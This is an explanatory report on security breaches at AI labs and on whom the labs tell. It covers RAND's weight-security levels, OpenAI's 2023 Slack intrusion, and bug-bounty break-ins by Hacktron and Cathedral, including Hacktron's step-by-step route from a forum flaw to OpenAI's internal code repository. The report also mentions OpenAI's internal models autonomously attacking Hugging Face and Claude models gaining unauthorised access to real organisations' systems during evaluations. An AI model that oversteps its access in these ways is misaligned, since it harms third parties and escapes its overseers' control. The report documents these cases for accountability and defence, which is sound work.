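# Security breaches at AI labs and who is told about them

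## What intruders can take from an AI lab, and who may be told

A security breach at an AI lab occurs when a person or program gains unauthorised access to the lab's internal systems or their contents. Security specialists call this an intrusion. Intruders have included outside hackers, researchers looking for flaws, users of a supplier's systems, employees and the labs' own AI agents. The main companies concerned are the frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

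A lab that discovers a breach may tell its employees or board (internal disclosure), a particular outsider such as a regulator or customer (notification), or the public, through a post, a filing or a press statement (public disclosure). Notification is usually required by a law or a contract. A breach may lead to any of these without the others, and who the lab tells depends largely on what the intruder took.

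### What a lab holds

The most discussed asset is the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. RAND, a US research organisation, explains their value in a report on protecting weights (2024) by comparing the cost of training a model with the cost of running it. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a model of that generation cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief would still need computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, though he may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

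The loss falls first on the lab and its investors, whose spending now benefits a rival. It may also fall on people with no connection to the lab, because a thief can run the model without the restrictions and monitoring that the lab applies to its own service. Nor can the lab take the copy back. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. (Where a lab publishes its weights on purpose, there is nothing left to steal in that respect, though its other assets remain exposed.)

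Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods, code and research results that make training faster or models better. They are harder to guard than weights. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, so copying them takes time and leaves traces in network traffic. An architecture, as RAND points out, is far smaller, and someone can send it over a network or simply remember it. Many more people also need to know it, including the researchers who improve the model and the engineers who make it run efficiently. When such secrets are taken, the lab loses a lead over its competitors, and a government that regards that lead as a national asset may consider itself harmed too. The lab may never learn of the loss, because it still has the original information.

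Source code contains many of these secrets in a form that a competitor can run. An intruder can also search it for flaws that would let them back in.

Intruders can also copy customer data. This includes the medical questions, contracts and unreleased software that people and firms type into AI systems, as well as their names, e-mail addresses and payment details. Such a theft harms the customers but leaves the lab's technology untouched. Customers can protect themselves by changing a password or warning their own clients, but only if someone tells them about the theft.

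Stolen staff records expose employees to fraud, and at an AI lab they also help anyone who wants to recruit or threaten an insider. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times account of Anthropic hiring from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that watch its own staff. Before its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that people using false identities had sought jobs at the company and that it expected more to do so. It added that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they join.

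The last category is credentials: passwords, access keys and the tokens that programs use to prove their identity to each other. A credential is valuable only for what it gives access to, which may be a customer's database or a supplier's cloud account. The first account of a breach often understates its extent because investigators can't identify all the victims until they have traced everything the stolen credentials could open.

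### Who may be told

The lab's security team usually learns of a breach first, from its own monitoring or from an outsider who has noticed something. The team decides what to tell the executives, and the executives decide what to tell the board. Directors can replace managers and approve spending, but they can't use those powers to respond to a breach they haven't heard about. Constantin notes that OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service. Few boards are better placed to judge news of a breach, but OpenAI's still depends on executives to pass it on.

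Telling all staff is a larger step. Employees can watch for further attempts and argue about whether the lab's defences are adequate, but any of them can also pass the news on.

Outside the company, affected customers and third parties need facts they can act on. Regulators want to know whether the lab has met its duties and whether others face the same danger. Police and intelligence agencies can pursue the intruder, and may know from classified sources who it was. Investors want to know whether the loss changes the value of their investment, which became more pressing for Anthropic once it had public shareholders. The public comes last on most lists of whom to tell. A public announcement reaches researchers, legislators and competitors, but also the intruder, who learns from it what the lab has noticed.

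When intruders steal personal data, it is fairly settled which of these recipients to tell. The victims are identifiable people outside the lab who can reduce the harm if they know about the theft, and legislatures have given them a right to be told. These reasons apply less well when intruders steal a lab's secrets. The lab is the most obvious victim, so its managers can regard the matter as theirs to handle. Customers cannot protect themselves by changing a password. An announcement may also point other attackers to the same weakness or confirm to the thief that the documents are genuine.

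The opposing argument is that the lab is not the only party at risk. If a stolen method helps a hostile state build a dangerous model sooner, the harm reaches people who never dealt with the company, so they or their representatives have some interest in knowing how well it guards such methods. RAND's researchers accept that labs hold information they cannot responsibly share with outsiders, but also warn that one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond its own organisation. The disagreement is then about who counts as affected. Someone who sees the loss as commercial will be content if the executives and the board know. Someone who sees it as a national security matter will want the intelligence agencies told, and may well prefer that the public is not. When OpenAI suffered an intrusion in 2023, it told its staff but not the public.

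A December 2026 case that involved no theft gives an idea of how labs decide whom to tell when a secret is dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly reported the findings to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The public learned that the weaknesses exist, that they pose no immediate threat and that newer encryption standards do not share them. The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Disclosing in this order is defensible, because publishing the methods early would have helped attackers before anyone could switch to the newer standards. But without the dates, outsiders cannot check how promptly the companies reported the findings.

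### The RAND security levels

An intruder's chance of getting the weights depends on who the intruder is, and the usual measure of this comes from the same RAND report. RAND's *One Way to Make AI More Secure* announced the report to newsletter readers on 30 May 2024. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six national-security officials. They identified 38 distinct ways of attacking a lab to get its weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report. They then estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each attack, and from this derived five security levels, SL1 to SL5.

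| Level | Attackers that a lab at this level should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attackers, who spend moderate effort or do not single out the lab |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

SL4 adds defence against states, and reaching it from SL3 is expensive. For the nearer term, RAND recommended that labs keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, cut the number of people with access to the weights, and run a programme against insider threats. A lab could mostly carry out these measures within about a year. Defence against the strongest states would take more, such as physical limits on how much data can leave the network that holds the weights, or complete isolation of the networks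 used for training and research. In 2024 RAND's researchers judged that nobody could yet protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take some five years to develop. Labs earn their money by serving models over the internet, so a lab could not then meet SL5 and carry on its ordinary business.

The scale measures only how well a lab protects its weights against theft. RAND explicitly left the confidentiality of architecture, training data and source code out of its study, so a lab's level doesn't directly measure how safe its algorithmic secrets are, and it is an even weaker guide to the safety of its customers' data. This limit matters for nearly every incident in the following chapters.

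### The report of December 2026

Labs do not usually publish their security level. In *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that nobody states these levels publicly, and personally estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3, with perhaps a few of the most advanced starting on parts of SL4.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times published a less hopeful account, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, that rated security at OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah's summary, based on Reuters' reporting, said that Reuters could not independently verify the report and that neither company had immediately answered its request for comment.

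Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the White House's National Security Council and has examined how both companies protect themselves, let the newspaper use her name. She said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Gupta quotes her in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. She put that well below what a lab needs against a state such as China. Rosen now directs research at an AI policy think tank, according to World Journal's *Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*. She also explained why the labs have not reached a higher level: isolating systems, controlling the supply chain and restricting employees' access would slow improvements to models, at a real economic cost. Gupta also quotes Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, as saying that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

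OpenAI told the Financial Times that the security of its models was a core priority and described several layers of defence, some of which use AI, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*. Anthropic told the newspaper that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the task required companies and governments to work together. Of the summaries, only Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, reports that Anthropic disputed the description of the assessments, saying that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. Faisal writes for a small technology site, so this claim needs some caution. If it is right, the assessors were scoring from the outside and could have missed defences as easily as gaps.

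All these articles are based on one newspaper report, so their number does not make it stronger. Its finding that neither lab could reliably keep out a capable state is still easy to believe, at least for Anthropic, which conceded as much in a risk report in August 2026. Whether the two labs fully reach SL3 is much less certain, because the evidence comes from two people whom readers cannot identify and from Rosen's judgement. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* recounts how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI, but this does little to settle the question. The scale covers only the security of a lab's weights, and intruders can enter a company's systems without gaining access to them.

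### The four dates of an incident

A breach has at least four dates: when it occurs, when somebody detects it, when investigators understand it, and when the lab discloses it. Somebody may detect it through an alarm or a message from an outsider. Investigators understand it once they know roughly who did it, how, and what they took. Disclosure may have several dates, since staff, regulators and the public can hear months apart.

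The gaps between these dates have different causes. A long delay before detection suggests weak monitoring or a careful intruder. The time from detection to understanding depends on the quality of the lab's logs and how many systems the intruder touched. The time from understanding to disclosure depends mostly on when the lab decides to disclose. Critics and companies often disagree about the length of a delay because they count from different dates, and statutes also differ on which date starts the deadline.

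A case of misuse shows the sequence from detection to public disclosure, although nobody broke into the lab itself. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious activity in its coding tool, Claude Code. Its investigators later concluded that a group, which they attributed with high confidence to the Chinese state, had used the tool against roughly thirty organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic published its account, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), in November, about two months after detection.

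When an incident involves two organisations, they may disclose it at different times. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced on 16 July 2026 that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems. The public did not learn who was responsible until five days later, on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack.

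That disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own past security tests. On 30 July, within nine days of starting the search, it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which describes three occasions on which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. The delay between the incidents and the post was longer, and the evidence was already in Anthropic's own transcripts before the search began.

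## The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI that staff heard of and the public did not

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details about the design of the company's AI technology. Executives told the staff in April 2023. The public learned of it on 4 July 2024 from a New York Times article that relied on two unnamed people familiar with the incident. Most of what outsiders know still comes from that article, which The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*. OpenAI has since given the press a few short statements.

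No account gives the day the hacker got in or the day OpenAI noticed, so outsiders can't tell how long the hacker had access, or whether executives told staff within days of finding out or months later.

### What the hacker read

The hacker entered an online forum where employees discussed OpenAI's latest technologies, and took details from their conversations. According to the Times's two sources, the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Business Insider's *OpenAI's latest reputation problem* (2024) reports that OpenAI said the intrusion had not affected any source code repositories. The company also said it had found and fixed the underlying flaw, but did not describe it.

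In November 2026, Reuters reported more about the intrusion in an investigation of years of employees' complaints about security at OpenAI. Its report appears in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) and on the Indian news site NDTV. According to Reuters, the hacker had taken details about GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI answered that the hacker had reached only channels open to the whole company on Slack, a workplace chat service. These channels are probably the "forum" mentioned in the first report.

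OpenAI's answer that the channels were open to the whole company is weak evidence that their contents were harmless. A company would not normally post its most sensitive work where every employee can read it, but five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company used to keep much of its research documentation on Slack and on GitHub, a service for storing code, and that this worried some employees. One of the five, and OpenAI itself, said that the company had since restricted access to sensitive work. These accounts describe OpenAI's general habits and do not establish which documents were in the channels that the hacker read.

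Other outlets retold the Times article with small changes. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* says the intrusion probably exposed no algorithms, which is hard to reconcile with the theft of design details unless "algorithms" means working code. The Dutch technology site Tweakers, in *'OpenAI hield diefstal bedrijfsgeheimen verborgen'*, writes that employees used the forum to discuss services the company had not yet announced. Some articles mention more than one hacker, while the Times mentions only one. Where these versions conflict, the Times is more reliable because its reporters spoke to people who knew about the incident.

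A more serious difficulty is that the forum hack may have happened before Leopold Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI. Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom the company dismissed in April 2024, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June that a "major security incident" had occurred a few weeks after he wrote a security memo that he sent to the board. Both the Times and Reuters connect his approach to the board with the hack. But he also said he lost his job just before his "cliff", the date on which an employee's first shares vest. If his cliff came after the customary year, he joined around the time of the all-hands meeting or later, too late to have written a memo weeks before the hack. He may have been describing a second incident that OpenAI has not made public, or his cliff may have followed an unusual schedule.

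### Who heard in 2023, and who did not

OpenAI's executives told staff about the intrusion at an all-hands meeting in the San Francisco offices. They also told the board, which the Times article does not mention but an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to the technology site TechRepublic. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) quotes the company as having shared the matter "with our Board and employees last year". Business Insider was therefore wrong to say that the company "never mentioned it to anyone". ITPro dates both disclosures to April 2023, but OpenAI's statement gives only the year, so it is unclear whether the board or the staff heard first.

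OpenAI did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. The Times's sources gave two reasons. The executives kept the news from the public because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. They also saw no danger to national security, because they thought the hacker was a private individual and knew of no link to any foreign state.

The Times gives the second reason and then immediately mentions that OpenAI did not report the breach to the FBI, without stating that one caused the other. Jackson explicitly connects the two, while Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* attributes the decision to the incident's limited scope. Jackson's reading is the natural one, but the public knows the executives' reasoning only secondhand, and they may have had other reasons too.

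### The absence of customer data

The first reason is a good one if the purpose of an announcement is to let victims protect themselves, since customers could have done nothing about the stolen conversations.

A rival, however, may learn from a lab's internal discussions which methods work and which the lab has tried and abandoned. This can harm people who were never customers, even if no customer data is stolen. When they heard about the hack, some OpenAI employees feared that China could steal technology that was still mostly a tool for work and research but might eventually endanger US national security.

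The danger in 2023 was arguably small. Conversations about a model are much less useful than its code, and a rival would still have needed the chips, data and engineers to make use of them. Models were also less capable then. The Times cited studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and others that found AI was not significantly more dangerous than search engines. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the newspaper in June 2024 that her company's latest technology would probably not do society great harm if somebody else owned it. She said it was "really speculative" whether it could speed up a bad actor's work later on.

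Her answer concerns the danger of one generation of models, but methods stay useful for longer. A lab builds each model partly on what it learned from the one before, and a thief who copied the lab's notes can do the same. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, made a related point at a Silicon Valley event that June, arguing that people have a responsibility to take even unlikely outcomes seriously if their impact would be high. Nobody could have known in April 2023 how much the stolen details would matter by 2026. That uncertainty is a reason not to treat the theft as minor, but it hardly shows that OpenAI should have issued a press release. A confidential report to the government would have addressed the same concern without making the theft public.

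The executives' reported reason for not telling the public was based on the category of data involved, not on an estimate of what the secrets were worth, and legal duties to notify people begin at roughly that category. *Is OpenAI Truly Safe*, an article on Techstrong.ai, points out that OpenAI, as a private company, did not have the breach-reporting obligations of a public one. The article quotes Steve Benton, a vice president at the security firm Anomali, who said that organisations protecting their reputation "will live within the bounds of what they are obliged to disclose". On his view, OpenAI's silence was not unusual. The company told outsiders as much as it thought it had to, and whether today's laws would have required it to tell them more is a separate question.

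### The hacker as a private individual

The second reason became firmer as OpenAI repeated it. The Times reported that executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. A few days later, Business Insider reported that the company described the hacker as a private individual without government affiliation. OpenAI may have learned more between April 2023 and July 2024, or someone may have shortened a cautious belief into a flat statement. The company published no evidence for either version.

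The hacker's name would have been the best evidence of whether a government was involved. If a demand for money, an online boast or some other trace had led to a real person, investigators could have looked into that person's employer, finances and contacts. Without a name, they would have had to rely on technical clues, such as the addresses the hacker connected from, the tools used and the searches run inside the forum. Those searches could show whether the hacker went straight to discussions of one research programme or browsed. But technical clues can rarely rule out a state. Government hackers rent ordinary servers and borrow ordinary tools, so a company that finds no sign of a government in its logs may be dealing with an amateur or with a careful professional.

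The line between private individuals and governments is also not very clear. Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity lawyer whom both ITPro and Jackson quote, said that state-backed crime groups and mercenaries were aggressively targeting AI companies. Someone who broke in out of curiosity could still sell the material afterwards. Even if OpenAI had correctly identified the hacker, that would not have shown where its secrets went next.

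The FBI was well placed to test the executives' belief about the hacker. Federal investigators can compare an intruder's addresses and tools with those from other cases, including classified ones that no company can see. Tweakers notes that many companies report such incidents so that someone can investigate whether a hostile state is behind them. If OpenAI did not call the FBI because of the executives' belief, as Jackson says, it skipped a check that might have shown the belief was wrong.

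OpenAI could have had a good answer to this if it knew the culprit's name and was satisfied that he was a hobbyist. It would then have had less to gain from an investigation, which would have occupied its engineers and given more people a chance to leak the story. If OpenAI was in that position in 2023, it could have said so when the story broke, with little harm to itself, but outsiders still have only the company's word.

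Many employees drew a different lesson from the hack. If one person acting alone could read a leading AI lab's internal discussions, a state's hackers presumably could too. This holds even if the executives were right about who was responsible. The attacker they described would probably belong at SL1 or SL2 on RAND's scale for weights, so their explanation makes the theft itself less alarming but suggests that OpenAI's defences were weaker than if a state had been responsible.

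It is also unclear why the hacker got no further than the forum. William Saunders, who worked at OpenAI for three years, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that there were long periods in which vulnerabilities would have let him, or hundreds of other engineers, bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4 (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024). He was talking about insiders and did not mention the hack. But an outsider who obtains an employee's access may be able to do the same, so the hacker's failure to reach the models does not by itself prove that OpenAI had protected them well.

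### What telling the staff did

Reuters' sources said that employees had raised concerns about security with senior leaders and the board since before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, and that some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. After the all-hands meeting in April 2023, they could point to an actual theft. According to the Times, the news led employees to question how seriously OpenAI was treating security and exposed divisions within the company over the risks of AI.

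It is harder to tell whether this improved anything. Employees could argue for better defences, but they couldn't allocate money or engineers. OpenAI fixed the flaw, and Matt Knight, its head of security in 2024, told the Times that the company had begun investing in security years before ChatGPT. But Saunders testified that internal security "was not prioritized", and three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, which employees often modified for their own work. The company replied that it now does so, and that it has a strong approach under Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer who joined in October 2024, a year and a half after the meeting.

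Directors have more leverage, but they also need to know what is wrong. In Patel's interview, Aschenbrenner said the board had apparently "hassled leadership about security" after he shared his memo. If so, his frank description of the company's weaknesses moved at least some directors to act. There is no account of how directors responded when executives told them about the hack, or of how much detail the executives gave.

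The meeting also meant that many people knew about the intrusion. In the same June 2024 interview, Patel said OpenAI had a couple of hundred researchers, and an all-hands meeting is for the rest of the staff too. A secret shared that widely is hard to keep, even if each person is unlikely to reveal it. Suppose 300 people know, and each independently has a one in 200 chance of telling a reporter in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is about 78 per cent. These figures are invented, but the result changes little if most employees are less likely to talk and a few angry ones are more likely to.

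Given those odds, fifteen months is a long time, and OpenAI's contracts probably helped to keep people quiet. In an August letter to the company, US Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024) described clauses under which departing employees would lose their vested shares if they criticised OpenAI. The company had said in May 2024 that it would stop using and enforcing these clauses. In early June, Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reported Aschenbrenner's reference to a major security incident, without details, and OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment. The Times article followed a month later. This sequence suggests that people felt freer to talk, although neither of the newspaper's sources is on record as saying so.

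When the story came out, OpenAI had to defend its silence as well as its security. Business Insider treated the breach as one of the company's reputation problems. Shortly before the coverage, an engineer had posted that ChatGPT's Mac app stored users' conversations without encryption, and OpenAI patched the app within days of the post. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) discussed the breach and the app flaw together.

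Executives at other labs could conclude from this that a lab which tells its whole staff about a breach should expect the public to find out, and should prepare its own accurate account. Or they could decide to tell fewer employees next time. That would be a bad outcome, because the April meeting was the most open step OpenAI took, and without it the public might never have heard of the hack.

### The reaction in Washington

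Critics outside the company objected to the silence at least as much as to the hack. The Center for AI Policy's *OpenAI's Undisclosed Security Breach* (12 July 2024) said the decision not to disclose the hack had left many people questioning OpenAI's transparency and accountability. Kolochenko thought there was a strong possibility that other incidents had occurred.

On 22 July 2024 five U.S. senators, Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They noted that the company was now working with national security and defence agencies on tools to protect critical infrastructure, and called insecure AI systems unacceptable. Most of the letter's twelve questions were about safety research, product testing and the treatment of employees. In the fifth, which cited the Times article in a footnote, the senators asked what OpenAI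 was doing or planned to do to stop criminals and foreign adversaries from stealing its models, research or intellectual property. In another, they asked whether employees had raised concerns about the company's cybersecurity.

The senators asked about present and future protections, which allowed OpenAI to respond by describing its security programme. They did not ask the questions that only the company could answer: when it had detected the hack, how it had identified the hacker, and why it had told neither the FBI nor the public.

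Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July, before the 13 August deadline. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that he restated a promise to devote 20 per cent of the company's computing resources to safety research, said that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements except where they were mutual, and pointed to a new safety and security committee. OpenAI had announced that committee in May, before the Times article. Bloomberg does not mention any answer about the hack.

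Warren and Trahan quoted other parts of the same reply when they wrote to Altman on 8 August. OpenAI had told the senators about an "Integrity Line", introduced in March 2024, through which staff could raise concerns anonymously, and about a handbook that allowed them to report to government agencies. Warren and Trahan asked how many reports the line had received, how many had reached the board, and whether OpenAI had penalised anyone for making one, but they did not ask about the 2023 intrusion.

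When Saunders testified on 17 September, Congress had largely shifted from discussing what labs must report to discussing what their employees may say. He asked legislators for a clear point of contact for people inside AI companies and legal protection for those who used it. Both would have been useful to an employee who left the April 2023 meeting believing that the government should know about the hack.

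## Break-ins by outside researchers under bug bounty programmes

Labs also run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws and set rules on what they may touch and publish. In 2026 two small security firms, Hacktron and Cathedral, got into internal systems at OpenAI and Anthropic. They reported their findings to the labs, so neither lab had to work out who the intruder was, whereas OpenAI had to in 2023. As before, the public learned of the break-ins late, and not from the labs.

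### How coordinated disclosure works

Bounty programmes follow coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells the system's owner privately, gives the owner time to repair it, and then publishes. The finder waits because attackers could use a published flaw before it is repaired. Publishing afterwards lets other companies learn from the flaw and gives the owner more reason to repair it quickly.

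The owner first sets the scope, the list of systems that outsiders may test. It also promises not to take legal action against people who follow its rules (a "safe harbour"). Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in most countries, so researchers who test systems outside the scope risk prosecution.

A researcher who finds a flaw decides when to report it, since the company may not know that it exists. In an earlier version of its rules on Bugcrowd, the platform that handles its bounties, OpenAI told researchers to report promptly and to use only their own accounts. If a flaw exposed confidential data, they had to stop testing, report it at once and delete any copies of the data.

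Once a researcher reports a flaw, the company decides how quickly to repair it, how serious to call it and how much to pay. OpenAI also required researchers to keep the details confidential until its security team authorised their release, which the team aimed to do within 90 days of receiving the report. A researcher who had heard nothing after 90 days still had no permission to publish. Researchers can publish anyway, but they risk losing the payment and the safe harbour. A company can also abuse the arrangement, as Uber did when it used a bounty payment to hide a breach.

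OpenAI allows itself more freedom to disclose flaws it finds in other people's software than it allows researchers who find flaws in its own. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), it reports flaws privately and usually publishes only if the software's maker agrees, but in certain circumstances it may tell the public or other parties without the maker's consent. It also generally stays out of other companies' bounty programmes, and so avoids confidentiality terms like those in its own programme.

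A bug report can be rejected before anyone at the lab reads it. The security firm PromptArmor found that a tool for viewing OpenAI's logs could leak data, and reported this through Bugcrowd. According to PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs*, the report was closed as "Not applicable" despite four follow-ups. Bugcrowd's staff had assessed it, so OpenAI had not seen it. OpenAI confirmed the flaw and began fixing it only after PromptArmor published its findings.

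A researcher who publishes without an answer from the lab risks raising a false alarm. A developer who writes as requilence (2025) thought he had received another user's data from an OpenAI model and reported it on 29 May 2025. He got an automated acknowledgement, followed up in June, and published a warning on 15 July, 47 days after his report. OpenAI then explained that the model had received an empty input and hallucinated the reply, and he apologised. A short answer from a person in June would probably have prevented the false alarm.

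Researchers who are paid a bounty may still lack permission to publish. By Uzonyi's own account of the correspondence, in *Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI accepted his report of a possible leak between users and paid him $2,000, but had not approved his material for release.

### Hacktron and OpenAI

Hacktron's researchers began on 23 July 2026 with OpenAI's public discussion forum, which runs on software from another company, Discourse. They found that the forum handled certain image files unsafely, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Mint reprinted. The developers of the faulty component had repaired it about a year earlier, but Discourse had not adopted the repair, writes Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*. (She dates the events to June, but the other reports agree on July.)

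The researchers had access to a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 for vetted security specialists, but it could not produce a reliable attack. While the researchers were working, Anthropic released Opus 5, which produced one. On 25 July the researchers took control of the server that ran OpenAI's forum.

The server held the tokens that keep users signed in. Because of a flaw in OpenAI's own login system, these tokens also worked on ChatGPT and on Codex, the company's coding tool. Some belonged to OpenAI employees, one of whom had connected Codex to the company's internal code repository. The researchers used that connection to propose a change to a documentation file, adding their firm's name to prove they had been there. Nobody accepted the change. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, says the researchers went from their first discovery to the repository in under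 72 hours.

Hacktron reached a code repository, which OpenAI says the 2023 hacker did not. People familiar with the company's systems told the Journal that the repository, called Monorepo, holds OpenAI's algorithmic secrets, though probably not its model weights. According to Plumb, a single account can expose so much because GitHub, which hosts the repository, lets a company restrict who can change particular parts of it, but anyone who can read one part can read all of it.

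Hacktron's researchers and OpenAI describe the access differently. Hacktron wrote that what it could theoretically reach was "huge, including GitHub, Slack and emails". OpenAI described what the researchers had actually opened, and its review of GitHub found "limited reads" of metadata and code changes in private repositories.

Both descriptions can be true. The researchers say they stopped short of reading the source code. A code change contains code, so OpenAI's finding implies they saw a little of it, unless the changes were their own. Either way, "limited reads" is better evidence of the researchers' restraint than of OpenAI's defences, because a thief with the same access would have had reason to keep reading.

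The fault in the image component had been fixable for about a year, so someone else may have taken the same route before July. None of the coverage quotes OpenAI on whether anyone did. Joshua Saxe, a security executive who reviewed Hacktron's report, told the Journal that until the previous year only a few thousand people were expert at finding such bugs, and that AI agents now let less skilled people find them. The security firm ThreatDown told the newspaper that criminals could pay as little as $800 for illicit access to the kind of account Hacktron had used.

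Reports also disagree about whether the researchers continued after notifying OpenAI. In Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts*, they prove their access to the code and then report the flaws. The Hacker News gives the reverse order. According to Deutscher, Hacktron notified OpenAI about three hours after taking over the forum, and only then entered an employee's account to find out how far the problem extended.

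If Deutscher is right, the researchers went on testing after they had reported. In every version of events, they used an account that wasn't theirs, which OpenAI's earlier rules forbade unless the company had authorised it. But if Hacktron had followed the rules strictly and stopped at the forum, it could have reported only a bug in someone else's software and a suspicion about OpenAI's login system. OpenAI might not have learned that the two could be combined to reach its code.

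OpenAI thanked the researchers, limited what the forum's tokens could access, and revoked the affected tokens and sessions. According to Hacktron, OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the first report. Discourse told the Journal that it had fixed its software the day it heard about the problem.

On 1 September OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500. It said the award "recognizes the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse", because the forum was outside the scope of its programme. The sum matches the top of the ordinary range on the earlier version of OpenAI's programme page. OpenAI had already raised its maximum for exceptional findings from $20,000 to $100,000, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*. The researchers had spent just under $3,000 on AI usage, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026). A criminal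 buyer would presumably have paid much more for access to a leading AI lab's code.

Hacktron published its account on 18 September, 55 days after the break-in, and the Journal's article appeared the same day. No report mentions whether OpenAI approved the date. OpenAI's systems had been safe from this attack since late July, so its users gained little from the rest of the wait. The wait may have done more to protect other companies. Hacktron had found related faults in the image component and had found the problem at other firms, including Salesforce, and publishing earlier could have helped attackers reach them.

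This argument applies to the technical details but not to the fact of the break-in. OpenAI could have announced in August that researchers had reached its internal code through flaws it had since repaired, without naming the component. It did discuss its security that month. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a programme of improvements that followed when OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, but does not mention Hacktron. The day after Hacktron's post, The Hacker News noted that OpenAI had still not publicly described the login flaw.

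There is no evidence of what OpenAI told its staff about Hacktron, or when. The closest is a remark by Greg Brockman, the company's president, who said in the week of the disclosure that OpenAI had taken a quarter of its production engineers off their projects and told them, "You are now defending." According to OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing*, more than 250 people took part in a recent security effort, apparently the same one. Those engineers knew that something serious had happened, but the attack on Hugging Face was reason enough for the order, and they may have heard only about that attack. The employees whose accounts Hacktron entered would have had to log in again when OpenAI cancelled their sessions. It is not known whether anyone explained why to them or to ordinary users of the forum, whose accounts had been open to the same attack.

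### Cathedral and Anthropic

Cathedral, a firm only months old, told Anthropic in early October 2026 that it had gained access to the company's systems. The Washington Post made this public on 26 October, after its reporters had seen a draft of Cathedral's report. Inc. Russia gives one of the fullest summaries of the Post's article.

Cathedral tested Anthropic's security under the company's bounty programme. Its researchers first spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. They then turned to programs that Anthropic, like many other companies, buys for sales and administrative work. Cathedral's AI agents needed less than 12 hours to find flaws in these programs that gave access to meeting transcripts, data on salaries and job offers, and employees' Slack messages about the company's most advanced models. The 12 hours reported in headlines exclude the earlier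 days of failed attempts. Cathedral also notified the makers of the programs, whose names remain secret for security reasons.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems. These held contact details for some customers and partners, and basic records of user accounts. The company said Cathedral had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

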